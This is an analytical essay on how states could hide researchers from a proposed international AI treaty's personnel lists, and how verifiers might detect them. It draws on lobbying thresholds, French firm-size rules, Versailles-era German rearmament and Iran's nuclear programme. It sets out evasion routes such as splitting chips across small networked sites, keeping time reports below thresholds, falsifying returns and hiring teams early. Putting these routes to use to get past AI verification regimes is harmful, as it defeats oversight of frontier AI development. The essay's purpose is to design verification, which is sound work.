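The United States has a time threshold of this kind for lobbyists. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one contact with certain officials about legislation or policy. The definition excludes anyone who spends less than 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months.

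The statute's 20 per cent threshold applies to the time a lobbyist spends on one client, not to their total working time, as people often describe it. An adviser who does 30 hours of lobbying and 120 hours of other work for a client is at exactly 20 per cent and has to register. One more hour of other work for that client would lower the share to 19.9 per cent, below the threshold, even though the adviser does the same amount of lobbying. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by setting its threshold in hours, so that doing extra work on something else wouldn't affect whether a person meets it.

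The requirement that a lobbyist make more than one contact creates a separate gap. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue but has contacted only one congressman, once. Her company does not have to register until she contacts him again. By the same logic, someone who plans a campaign full-time but leaves every call to a registered colleague never counts as a lobbyist.

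The Monkey Cage's *Shadow lobbyists and the revolving door* (2013) quotes a law professor's remark that a person can do "a hell of a lot of lobbying" in 19 per cent of the time they spend working for a client. *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (LaPira, 2013) reports on a random sample that LaPira and Herschel Thomas drew from a commercial directory of lobbyists. Of the people paid to influence policy, 52.3 per cent (±5.1 points) were unregistered, having reported no lobbying in 2012. Among former federal employees, the share was 41 per cent.

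LaPira counted everyone in the private sector whose paid job was to influence policy, whether or not they met the legal definition of a lobbyist. Many were presumably below the threshold, so the estimate does not mean that half of Washington's lobbyists break the law. The method also needed a directory that listed unregistered people, who had a commercial reason to be in it, and nobody will publish such a directory of covert AI researchers.

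d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked at what unregistered people contribute. They followed former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering, and found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when one arrived. Unregistered recruits with no background in Congress had no comparable effect. The best-known case is Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader who joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a policy adviser. Its lobbying revenue went from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

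The increase was about what a typical registered lobbyist brings in. d'Este and colleagues find it hard to believe that people achieved this in less than a fifth of their time, and suspect that many ignored the rule. They may be right, but some of these people could have stayed within the law by giving advice and leaving lobbying contacts to colleagues. Someone well known might also attract clients while doing little work.

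Official checks would not settle the matter, because they concentrate on people who have already registered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviews a sample of lobbyists' reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 per cent of the larger reports. But the law does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register, or lobbyists to keep supporting records. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the register is complete.

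### A bulge below the limit

If many people arrange their work to stay below a threshold, more of them than expected will be just under it. Economists call this surplus "excess mass", meaning the number of people observed just below the threshold minus the number a smooth distribution predicts. To measure it, a verifier would fit a curve to the distribution of hours well away from the threshold, where nobody has a reason to adjust their hours, and extend the curve through the range near the threshold.

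French employment law is the classic example. Companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet other obligations. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted French companies by size. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, and the curve they fitted for manufacturing implies about 4 per cent fewer companies with 50 employees than with 49. The actual drop was far larger, with unusually many companies just below 50 employees and unusually few from 50 to about 59. Companies just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12 per cent of those with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47.

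Garicano and colleagues concluded that the law was keeping companies small, but their main figures came from headcounts that employers reported on their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each company's size from individual employees' payroll records, and the bulge disappeared. Many companies had apparently kept declaring 49 employees after growing past 50.

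The two groups disagree about how to read the payroll data. Garicano and colleagues still saw a fainter jump at 50 in one version of the data, and they doubted that employers would risk fines and prison by lying. They also showed that random errors in a headcount can almost hide a real bulge, so its absence from the payroll data does not prove that employers lied.

But Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, also found that companies with 50 employees on the payroll were unusually likely to under-declare by exactly one. Those with 51 were unusually likely to under-declare by exactly two, and so on, always bringing the declared number to 49. If payroll errors were blurring a real bulge at 49, companies with 48 on the payroll should also have been unusually likely to declare one too many, but they weren't. They also note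 that a false headcount on a tax return carried no real penalty. Some companies may have stayed small on purpose, but a good part of the bulge came from under-reporting.

More people than expected just below the threshold would be a sign that people care about it. A verifier would need a second set of records to tell whether they had changed their work or only what they wrote down.

To apply the test to AI researchers, a verifier would need time reports from people on both sides of the threshold, because a list that names only those above 20 per cent has no entries at 19. Suppose 5,000 researchers report the share of their time they spend on frontier research, in whole percentages, and a smooth curve predicts that 20 of them will report 19 per cent. If the project described above were hidden among them, the verifier would find 231 people reporting 19 per cent.

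The state could make the bulge less obvious by spreading people evenly between 10 and 19 per cent. The average share would fall to 14.5 per cent, so the project would need 276 people, or about 28 at each percentage point. This would raise the number at each point from an expected 20 or so to about 48, which would still stand out. In a country with ten times as many researchers, the increase would be from about 200 to 228, which might only reflect a small error in the verifier's curve.

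Small lists are harder to test. If the curve predicts two people at 19 per cent, chance alone would put six or more there in about one of every 60 honest laboratories, giving the verifier a false lead. Honest employers may also keep people just below the limit to avoid the paperwork, and many people will record about one day a week as exactly 20 per cent.

Invented records defeat the test. The French bulge appeared because thousands of employers independently picked the same convenient number. A government that fills in the returns for its own covert project can report a natural-looking spread of low percentages for its 40 full-time researchers, and the curve will stay smooth. Looking for excess mass is therefore better at catching many companies that each avoid a rule on their own than one state that coordinates false returns.

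### Many small sites

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters had a similar weakness. A state could have split thousands of chips among sites below this limit and linked them over the internet, with each site training on a different part of the data. Under the draft, chips working together counted as one cluster, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one site, the state could deny that it was connected to any others.

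In April 2026 MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, added a memory limit. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Using a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments, MIRI estimated that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one.

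Like the personnel threshold, the lower chip limit makes avoidance harder mainly by increasing the number of people and places that could reveal the project. It doesn't help a verifier prove that one small site is connected to another. It also doesn't affect a team that needs only a few chips for small experiments, since eight H100s have half the permitted memory.

### Adding the pieces together

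An aggregation rule closes the gap more directly, by adding up everyone's contributions and comparing the total with the threshold. Canada's lobbying law works this way for companies and other organisations. According to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*, an organisation must register once its employees together spend eight hours on lobbying in any four weeks. In the office's example, one employee spends three hours drafting a letter, two others spend a combined three hours on an information package, and four people attend a half-hour meeting. Together this makes eight hours, so the organisation must register even though nobody has worked more than a few hours.

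The eight-hour limit took effect on 19 January 2026. *Federal Lobbying Rules Have Changed* (Krynitzki, 2026) explains that the previous limit was about 32 hours, based on 20 per cent of one full-time job. New registrations rose from 181 in December to 412 in January, according to the *Registry of Lobbyists* (Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada). *Corporate employee lobbying up more than 70% after changes to registration requirements* (Penrose, 2026) reports that corporate registrations of in-house lobbyists in January were more than double the monthly average of the previous five years. The law already allowed employees' work to be added together and did not change, so the increase shows the effect of a lower limit more than that of aggregation.

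Adding together the hours of all staff can still miss a lot of work if the limit is high. British Columbia used to let an organisation's staff do up to 100 hours of lobbying a year between them without registering. It dropped this rule in 2020. According to testimony on publications.gc.ca, the Canadian government's publications site, the rule had allowed considerable amounts of lobbying to go unreported.

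An AI treaty could add up the time of everyone on a project and cover all of them once the total passed one full-time job. If each person spent 19 per cent of a full-time job on the project, all six would be covered once the sixth joined. It would be hard to decide which work belongs to the same project. Seven groups at seven universities may share a funder, a code library and a manager, or they may have nothing in common except their subject. The verifier would have to find links that the state already knows about.

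People who don't know what their work is for cannot be responsible for declaring it. Canada puts the duty to register on an organisation's most senior paid officer, and a treaty could similarly put the duty to declare on whoever funds or directs a project. At least one person has to understand how the pieces fit together for the project to produce anything.

Aggregation mostly burdens people who contribute very little. Krynitzki warned Canadian charities that routine contact with officials might now require registration. CFIB's *New Federal Lobbying Registry Rules Might Consider You a Lobbyist* gives small businesses a similar warning, since time spent seeking a grant counts toward the eight hours. AI researchers could face worse than paperwork, because a rival's intelligence service might receive their names.

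A lawful, monitored project might have 30 full-time researchers and 300 people who each help for two hours a month. The helpers would do about 11 per cent of the work, but under a strict aggregation rule they would make up 91 per cent of the names. A reasonable compromise would be to name only people who give at least 5 per cent of their time and to report everyone else's hours as a single total, which here would be 600 a month. A state that tried to run the 40-person project entirely with unnamed helpers would need 1,000 of them, and would have to report about 6,400 hours a month or falsify the total.

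Exempting small organisations would be simpler but riskier. British Columbia now has no minimum number of hours, but it exempts organisations with fewer than six employees, according to a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca. In an AI treaty, the same exemption would let a state avoid listing 40 researchers by dividing them among eight companies of five, unless the treaty counted companies with a common owner or funder as one.

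## Could people be hired before the covered project begins?

A state could also keep researchers off a list by hiring them before the duty to declare them begins. That duty usually starts when the treaty takes effect or when a project first meets the treaty's definition. Before then, the state can recruit researchers and let them learn to work together under another description, such as a university institute for machine translation.

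Hiring before the treaty takes effect is lawful, and it helps the state mainly because nobody is watching yet. The earlier estimates of a team's chance of going unnoticed assumed that a verifier was already following experts when they disappeared. An expert who dropped out of sight two years before the verifier started work would not attract attention that way. The state breaks the treaty only if the team does covered work after the treaty takes effect and the state leaves its members off the list.

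A state can hire people before a covered project begins at any time, even ten years into a treaty. As long as they do only permitted work, none of them is a covered person, and the state's personnel list is correct and complete without them. When the state decides to cheat, it already has a working team and nobody has to change jobs. If recruiting a team takes a year and a verifier has a 5 per cent chance of noticing in any month, the recruitment goes unnoticed 54 per cent of the time. At the same monthly chance, a team that is already in place and needs only a month to prepare goes unnoticed 95 per cent of the time.

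### The Versailles rules on soldiers

The Allies faced a similar problem after the First World War, when they wanted to stop Germany from building up a trained reserve behind a small official army. Article 160 of the Treaty of Versailles, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, limited the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. This limit would not have been enough on its own, because if each soldier served one year, the army could have trained 1.2 million men in 12 years without exceeding it.

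The treaty therefore also regulated how long people served and where else they could train. The table summarises the rules in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 173 | No conscription; volunteers only |
| 174 | Soldiers serve 12 consecutive years; early discharges may not exceed 5 per cent of the army's permitted strength in any year |
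| 175 | New officers serve 25 years and retained officers serve until at least 45, with the same 5 per cent limit; former officers may not take part in military exercises |
| 176 | One officer school for each branch of the army, with student numbers tied to vacancies |
| 177 | Universities, schools and clubs may not teach military skills or have links with the war ministries |
| 178 | No preparations for mobilisation |
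| 179 | No military missions abroad; Germany must try to stop its nationals from joining or training foreign forces |

With 12-year terms and at most 5,000 early discharges a year, only about 160,000 men could serve in the army in its first 12 years. Articles 161 and 162 limited the army's civilian staff and the police, which made it harder to keep soldiers on under other job titles.

Some of these rules had no start date. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, point out that Article 173 said only that Germany "shall" abolish conscription. The Allies complained when it had not done so in the first months of 1920, but their legal position was weak. The ban on military training in clubs also had no start date. Germany also had eight months' notice, from the draft treaty of 7 May 1919 until the final version took effect on 10 January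 1920.

### Soldiers who left early

Germany evaded the limits on army turnover by letting soldiers leave before completing their 12 years of service. Allied inspectors reported in 1925 that early discharges had reached 25 per cent of the army's strength, although only 5 per cent a year was permitted. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuters summary of their report, which also accused Germany of concealing the military training of young people.

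The practice later returned in several forms. A British staff report described men who enlisted for 12 years but left after about three, others whom the army recruited for only three years, and members of patriotic associations who joined regular units for short courses. The British military attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men received training beyond the legal limits in 1929. That is a small number beside an army of 100,000, but training that many every year would produce 70,000 extra trained men in a decade.

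The police were another source of soldiers. The Allies let Germany expand its regular police to 150,000 men, one and a half times the size of the army. Former military officers led the police, who lived in barracks and took part in army manoeuvres. By the summer of 1935 the army had turned police reserves into three infantry divisions.

### Pilots before an air force

The closest parallel to early hiring is Germany's training of pilots, because the Treaty of Versailles allowed it no military air force. Burns and Urquidi write that General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, overruled his personnel office in 1923 and ordered the army to take in 180 experienced pilots as officers. From 1924 the defence ministry supported a company called Sportflug, which soon set up ten flying schools where serving and former officers could keep up their skills. A commercial pilots' school linked to the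 airline Lufthansa apparently trained military pilots too. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* adds that some small flying units posed as "advertising squadrons".

The navy used timing most directly. To stay within the letter of the treaty, it arranged for young men to learn to fly as civilians a year before they joined.

Training in combat aircraft was harder to disguise as a sport, so in 1924 the German army opened an airfield at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. About 120 fighter pilots trained there up to 1933. Nearly 100 observers trained there up to 1930, when observer training moved to Brunswick in Germany. In November 1930 the army had 167 flying officers on active service. The following year it had only 70 military aircraft, so Germany had built up its staff well ahead of its equipment.

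On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany already had an air force. The 120 pilots trained at Lipetsk gave it a head start, but they could only have been a small part of a force whose suppliers were building 425 aircraft a month in 1936. The army was also very short of trained staff officers, and it took more than 18 months to reach 300,000 men after Hitler ordered its expansion in 1933. A frontier AI project needs far fewer people, so a secret school that produced 120 capable researchers might supply its whole team.

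### What the inspectors and governments knew

The Allied commission that inspected German aviation had 258 officers at first but only 70 by August 1921. A smaller committee replaced it in May 1922, needed German permission for most of its inspections, and closed in August 1926. The inspectors of the German army stayed until January 1927. Much of the pilot training therefore took place when few foreign inspectors were in Germany, and they could not inspect Lipetsk anyway.

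Foreign governments still learned a good deal. Newspapers revealed the cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1926, and in September 1930 *Soviet Helps Germany* reported that a former Soviet air force officer had confirmed the secret training of German airmen in Russia. Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed many details but no important violation. They acknowledge that treaty violators may not write everything down.

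The Allies disagreed about what to do with this knowledge. In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German rearmament, and the British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the evidence. But Britain refused to take the matter to the League of Nations because it feared wrecking a disarmament conference and was unwilling to reveal secret sources to prove its case.

The Allies also overestimated how many Germans were ready to fight. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. This figure apparently included Nazi paramilitaries, most of whom trained only at weekends. The army had only about 170,000 men by the end of that summer. A verifier could make a similar mistake by treating everyone with a machine-learning degree as part of a rival's hidden research team.

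Versailles is an imperfect guide to a treaty that the United States and China might negotiate as equals. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, describes the control of defeated countries' weapons as unilateral, coercive and often punitive, and argues that such arrangements don't last because they are coercive. Germany had more reason to resent its obligations than a state that had helped write its own would have. But even a willing party might keep a team in reserve in case the other side cheated first.

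### How a team can outlast a project

A state can close a project and destroy its equipment but keep the people together. Article 160 of Versailles abolished the Great General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, but Seeckt moved much of its work to an office with four sections for home defence, organisation, statistics and training. British officials later noticed that the defence ministry's telephone directory listed a "Generalstab" (general staff) section that was missing from the official army list. Yet Burns and Urquidi also quote a historian who considers the new office legal and necessary, since even a small army needs planners. The same people could be doing legitimate work while preserving a forbidden organisation.

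Iran's nuclear weapons research is a more recent case. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes work that began in the late 1980s at the Physics Research Centre. In the early 2000s, this work became part of the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. According to the agency's information, Iran halted AMAD in late 2003, recorded its work in full, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to hide what had been done there. Fakhrizadeh later set up the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials as SPND.

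The IAEA concluded that Iran had a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards outside any coordinated effort. It found no credible signs of such activities after 2009. Iran denied that AMAD had existed as a weapons programme.

The evidence that AMAD's leader moved to SPND is clearer than the evidence that its staff did. Business Insider's *Iran's weaponization work went on for 6 years longer than believed* cites a 2012 Israeli intelligence cable, which said that scientists from the earlier work had formed SPND to preserve "the technical ability" and that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The cable came from an adversary's intelligence service, and neither it nor the IAEA's account of SPND's origins establishes how many scientists moved. If the cable is right, though, Iran preserved a capability for years without reopening the programme.

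A state could do the same with an AI team by giving it permitted work, a shared manager and an archive of its old code and notes. Only a few planners would need to know that the state might later want the team for something else.

Keeping such a team is expensive because people leave. If a fifth of its researchers left each year and weren't replaced, only about half would remain after three years, so the state would have to start with 78 people to end up with 40. Their skills would also become outdated, but this would matter less under a treaty that slowed research everywhere, because there would be fewer new methods to learn.

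### Why AI teams are easier to prepare

AI researchers can learn most of what they need at an ordinary university, whereas the pilots at Lipetsk needed an airfield and military aircraft, which somebody could photograph. Training a medical-imaging model teaches people to prepare data, run experiments and debug code, skills they would also use on a frontier model. They would still lack experience with very large training runs, but a small project looking for better methods might not need it.

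A waiting team could also practise by using known methods to train small models below the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, as long as it did no restricted research. Germany's officers got the same kind of preparation from sport flying.

Negotiators could copy Article 177 of the Treaty of Versailles and stop universities from teaching the relevant skills. But in March 1931, more than 11 years after that treaty took effect, the Allies were still dissatisfied with Germany's compliance with the article. A similar ban would also defeat an aim of Scher and colleagues, which is to keep today's AI in use and restrict research only narrowly.

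States would probably have more time to prepare than the eight months Germany had. Scher and colleagues do not expect quick adoption, and they propose reaching their full agreement in stages. Staging makes sense for building trust and inspection systems, but a dishonest state would also learn from each stage which researchers it should soon hide.

### Looking back before the start date

A look-back period would require states to declare people who did covered work before the treaty took effect. The checks suggested in Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues extend to former researchers. If negotiators turned this into a duty to declare those researchers, they would have to decide how far back it should go.

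The table shows whom two different periods would cover if a treaty took effect in January 2030.

| Person | Three-year look-back | Ten-year look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Left a frontier laboratory in 2028 | Covered | Covered |
| Left a frontier laboratory in 2024 | Missed | Covered |
| Graduated in 2029 and never did frontier research | Missed | Missed |
| Wrote chip software for weather forecasting | Missed | Missed |
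| Learned frontier methods in a covert team in 2032 | Missed | Missed |

A dishonest state could leave the first two people off its list anyway. But they probably have former colleagues and published papers, so a verifier would have a reasonable chance of learning their names and asking where they had gone. The state could not reply that they had stopped doing covered work before the treaty began.

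A look-back that starts on a fixed date would work better than one that covers a fixed number of years. Suppose talks begin in January 2027 and the treaty takes effect four years later with a three-year look-back. The state could move its researchers to other work during 2027 and never have to declare them. If the rule instead covered anyone who had done frontier research since January 2025, a delay in the talks would not help the state. The best date would be one before the talks became public.

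Longer look-back periods add many innocent people to the list. If a fifth of the 5,000 researchers at top AI companies left the field each year, a three-year period would add about 3,000 former researchers. Some would have moved abroad or retired, and all would have done work that was lawful at the time. They might reasonably object to having their names sent to a foreign intelligence service because of a job they had left.

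Versailles also had a kind of look-back provision, Article 175, which barred former officers from military exercises however long ago they had served. But Articles 173 to 179 did not require Germany to name these officers, which made the ban hard to check, and some of them trained at the Sportflug schools. The ban also did not cover the young men who learned to fly before joining the navy, because they had never been officers.

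### Keeping the list up to date

New graduates are the main gap in any look-back period, and the gap grows with time. If a country produced 1,000 capable graduates a year, after five years 5,000 people who had never done frontier research could join a covert project. Meanwhile, the researchers covered by the look-back would be getting older and changing careers. A look-back is therefore most useful in the first few years, when a covert project would depend most on people with frontier experience.

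Keeping names on the list after people leave would help track those who enter the field through permitted, monitored projects. A laboratory with 30 posts could replace its whole staff every six months and give 180 people experience in three years. A list of current staff would never show more than 30 of them, but a cumulative list would include all 180, so rotating staff would not hide anyone. The Treaty of Versailles addressed the same problem by requiring soldiers to serve for 12 years, a commitment few AI researchers would accept.

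Neither rule would apply to a team of graduates held in reserve who had done only permitted work. Article 178 banned preparations for mobilisation, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid states to keep such a team for restricted research. But without a document or a witness, it would be very hard to show why a state had hired 40 people to work on machine translation.

A more practical rule would be to list the regular users of every registered chip cluster, whatever they were working on. A reserve team that practised on one would be listed before its covert project began. The state could avoid this by keeping the team on 16 H100s or fewer, but the team would get less practice and its experiments would run more slowly.

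## Which records would show that someone is missing from the list?

A verifier could cross-check the declared list by comparing it with an independent record of the same people, such as a register of chip-cluster users. Anyone who is in the record but not on the list is a lead, and so is anyone who has stopped appearing in the record. A lead is false if there is an innocent explanation.

The table rates how well each of five kinds of record would reveal each of the five ways of leaving people off. "Probably" means checking the record would usually produce a lead if the verifier could see a genuine copy. The ratings are rough judgements for a project of a few dozen people.

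| Route | Publications and author lists | Payroll and social insurance | Travel and visa records | Professional networks | Computing and purchasing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state employment | Might: known authors fall silent | Would miss: the state can seal the files | Might: trips abroad stop | Might: profiles go out of date | Might: chip orders can lead to a site, though not to names |
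| Cover organisation | Might: too few papers for the staff, or an institute nobody can find | Might: the payroll may include undeclared people | Might: a visa form may name another employer | Might: no former students or colleagues | Might: more chips than the stated work needs |
| Foreign and dual-national staff | Might: a paper may give a new affiliation | Might: the home tax office may see foreign income | Probably: another state records the move | Probably: former colleagues hear about the job | Might: remote users log in from abroad |
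| Divided work | Would miss: everyone keeps publishing | Would miss: nobody changes employer | Would miss: nobody moves | Would miss: profiles stay accurate | Might: many accounts run similar software |
| Early hiring | Would miss: any silence began before the project | Would miss: the staff stay the same | Would miss: nobody moves when the work starts | Might: old profiles show past frontier work | Might: computer use jumps when the work starts |

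Only two of the 25 pairings are rated "probably", and both concern foreign staff. Travel records would still miss an engineer who works from home for a company in another country. Divided work is the hardest route to detect because the participants don't have to change anything visible about their lives. An unusual number of people just below the threshold might still reveal it if the time reports were honest.

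Computing and purchasing records might reveal a missing researcher whichever route the state used to hide them. Scher suggests that states could use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals as well as hiring. But these records mostly identify machines and accounts, so the verifier would still have to find out who uses them. A team with 16 H100s or fewer might also leave few such records.

The "mights" depend mainly on whether the missing person had a public career, so they are much weaker against unknown graduates.

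### Records at home and abroad

A check is more valuable if the state under suspicion can't alter the record. Most kinds of record exist in several copies, and the state controls only some of them.

| Record | Copies the state can usually control | Copies it usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Theses, university websites, domestic journals | Foreign journals and conference archives |
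| Payroll and social insurance | Nearly all current records | Tax and pension records from earlier jobs abroad |
| Travel | Passport and exit records | Foreign visa applications and entry records |
| Professional networks | Domestic platforms and alumni lists | Foreign platforms, former colleagues' memories |
| Computing and purchasing | Domestic cloud accounts and data-centre logs | Foreign chipmakers' sales and foreign cloud accounts |

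Payroll records are the most obvious place to look for a missing employee, but they are also the easiest for a government to falsify. With one instruction, it can have the tax file, the pension file and the employer's staff list changed so that they all agree. Suppose five checks each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden researcher. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 83 per cent. If all five rely on ministries that follow the same instruction, that chance may be no better than 30 per cent.

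The copies abroad can also be wrong, because researchers write their own professional profiles and fill in their own visa forms. Some of the Chinese military scientists whom Joske studied gave foreign colleagues the names of institutes that apparently didn't exist. Coverage is uneven too. LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, so checking LinkedIn profiles would work much less well for engineers in Hangzhou than for those in California.

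Foreign records are useful mainly when they contradict a state's declaration. If a researcher told a British visa officer in 2027 that she worked at an army institute, her state would struggle to declare her in 2030 as a lifelong specialist in medical imaging. China already penalises visitors for similar contradictions. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, says law firms have warned that a mismatch between someone's paperwork and their activities in China could lead to an entry ban of up to five years.

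Domestic records sometimes leak, as Russia's vehicle registrations and the stolen American personnel files did, but a treaty can't rely on that.

An international inspectorate has no border posts of its own, so it would need member states to share their visa and sales records. The IAEA similarly uses information that states voluntarily report about one another, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). Such reports can be very useful, but a state that wants to embarrass a rival may share only some of what it knows.

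### The physicist who noticed missing papers

The best-known case of missing publications revealing a secret project is from the Second World War. Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. He became an air force lieutenant after the German invasion but tried to keep up with uranium research. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote about it to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

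Flerov was right, and he noticed the missing papers because fission had been a busy, open field that he knew well. The lack of papers was partly deliberate, since the physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues since 1939 to withhold results on fission. A list of the American authors who had stopped publishing would have given an analyst a useful start on a staff list for the Manhattan Project, though some of them had gone to work on radar instead.

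The missing papers supported a suspicion of Western bomb work, but it took spies to confirm it. The Kremlin had their reports as well as Flerov's letter to Stalin, which is often credited with starting the Soviet bomb programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources revealed the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that Flerov was back from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

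### How the IAEA reads the literature

The IAEA also searches scientific articles, though mostly for what people have published rather than for signs that they have stopped. Its Open Source Information System collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, social media posts and journal articles that contain selected nuclear keywords. Krawec explains that the system adds new items twice a day and tags each one with the country, the facility, the author, the relevant stage of nuclear fuel production and a computer-generated estimate of its importance. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, then confirm or discard the items and correct the tags, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

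The agency compares this material with each state's declarations and with what inspectors have found, and draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. If a university publishes an article on a process that the state hasn't declared, the agency can ask the state about it. This check works because scientists like to publish and governments don't always review their papers first.

Krawec proposes a public database of the same kind for AI, covering model releases, research papers, conference proceedings, patents and chip shipments, and considers it one of the most practical ideas to borrow from the IAEA. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, though Krawec acknowledges that its coverage would be incomplete. Krawec suggests tagging entries by country, company, model and hardware, so a verifier looking for missing staff would need to add authors' names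 and the date each was last active.

Scher agrees that the IAEA's practice would transfer well to public AI research, but expects it to catch mainly people who break the rules openly, for example by posting banned results online for ideological reasons. A state that hides a project will forbid its staff to publish, so the verifier can only look, as Flerov did, for researchers who have stopped publishing.

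### Does silence still mean much?

A gap in a researcher's publications is evidence of covert work only if they would otherwise have published. Suppose 5,000 honest researchers each publish an average of two papers a year, at random times. The chance that one of them publishes nothing for two years is e^−4, or 1.8 per cent, so about 92 of the 5,000 would have a two-year gap by chance. If another 50 researchers had joined a covert project and stopped publishing, they would make up about a third of everyone with such a gap.

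If companies let their staff publish only one paper every two years on average, the chance that an honest researcher publishes nothing for two years rises to e^−1, or 37 per cent. The silent group then includes about 1,840 honest researchers, and the 50 hidden ones make up fewer than 3 per cent of it. Real publishing is less regular, since people take parental leave or spend years on one problem, so even more honest researchers would be in the silent group.

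Some leading companies have moved towards the second case. OpenAI withheld the size, design and training method of its GPT-4 model in 2023, and the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers by six months. Contributor lists for new models have partly made up for this by naming hundreds of people. But not every company publishes one, and a treaty that stopped new frontier models would also stop new lists.

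A bigger problem for Flerov's method is that the treaty would ban the research whose disappearance the verifier would be looking for. A state would stop publishing better training methods whether it complied or continued the work in secret. The verifier would therefore have to look for people who had stopped publishing altogether. A former frontier researcher who now writes about medical imaging could still work part-time on a covert project, but is less worrying than one who hasn't written anything, reviewed a paper or spoken at a conference for three years.

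Researchers who stop publishing, like those who leave their jobs, are easier to notice when several do so at once. If a university department keeps publishing but all seven of its specialists in efficient training stop in the same year, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, so a careful state would stagger their departures.

### China's list of travellers

China has been deciding which AI researchers are too important to travel freely, and those decisions could help a verifier identify people missing from the list. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a syndicated copy of Bloomberg's report of 26 May, says that some people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before going abroad. They include founders, researchers and executives. Beijing had long applied such rules to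 nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies. Before this change, some private-sector AI engineers only had to report their trips.

Bloomberg's anonymous sources said officials were "adding individuals to the list" based on their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. If this is accurate, someone in the Chinese government is already assessing AI researchers individually, using criteria fairly close to those a treaty might use to define covered persons.

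Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the controls had grown. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now need permission even for short trips, and Beijing plans to add more people over time. But *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) notes that the measures do not ban all travel by these people and that it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted person's family. Bloomberg had no official confirmation in May, when the industry ministry did not respond to its questions.

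These controls are separate from the new national rules on leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. Prior describes the national rules as a power to stop engineers and founders whose expertise threatens industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes narrower wording from the state-run China Daily, under which the rules cover people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten that security. An AI researcher who has broken no rule might therefore be free of the national ban but still need permission under the controls that Bloomberg reported.

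A verifier could ask China to compare its travel list with its personnel declaration. Suppose 900 people need permission to travel because of AI work, and 700 of them are also on the declaration. China would have to explain the other 200. Some would be investors, chip designers or company managers who do no covered research, and some would be relatives. These explanations are fairly easy to check, and anyone still unexplained would be a better lead than a researcher who had only stopped publishing.

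There may be no single list of AI researchers whose travel is restricted, because employers can enforce the restrictions by holding passports. State companies in China commonly hold their senior executives' passports, and Prior cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek asked some staff to surrender theirs. Even if there is a list, members of a covert military project would probably come under separate travel rules, and a dishonest state could remove their names before showing it to anyone.

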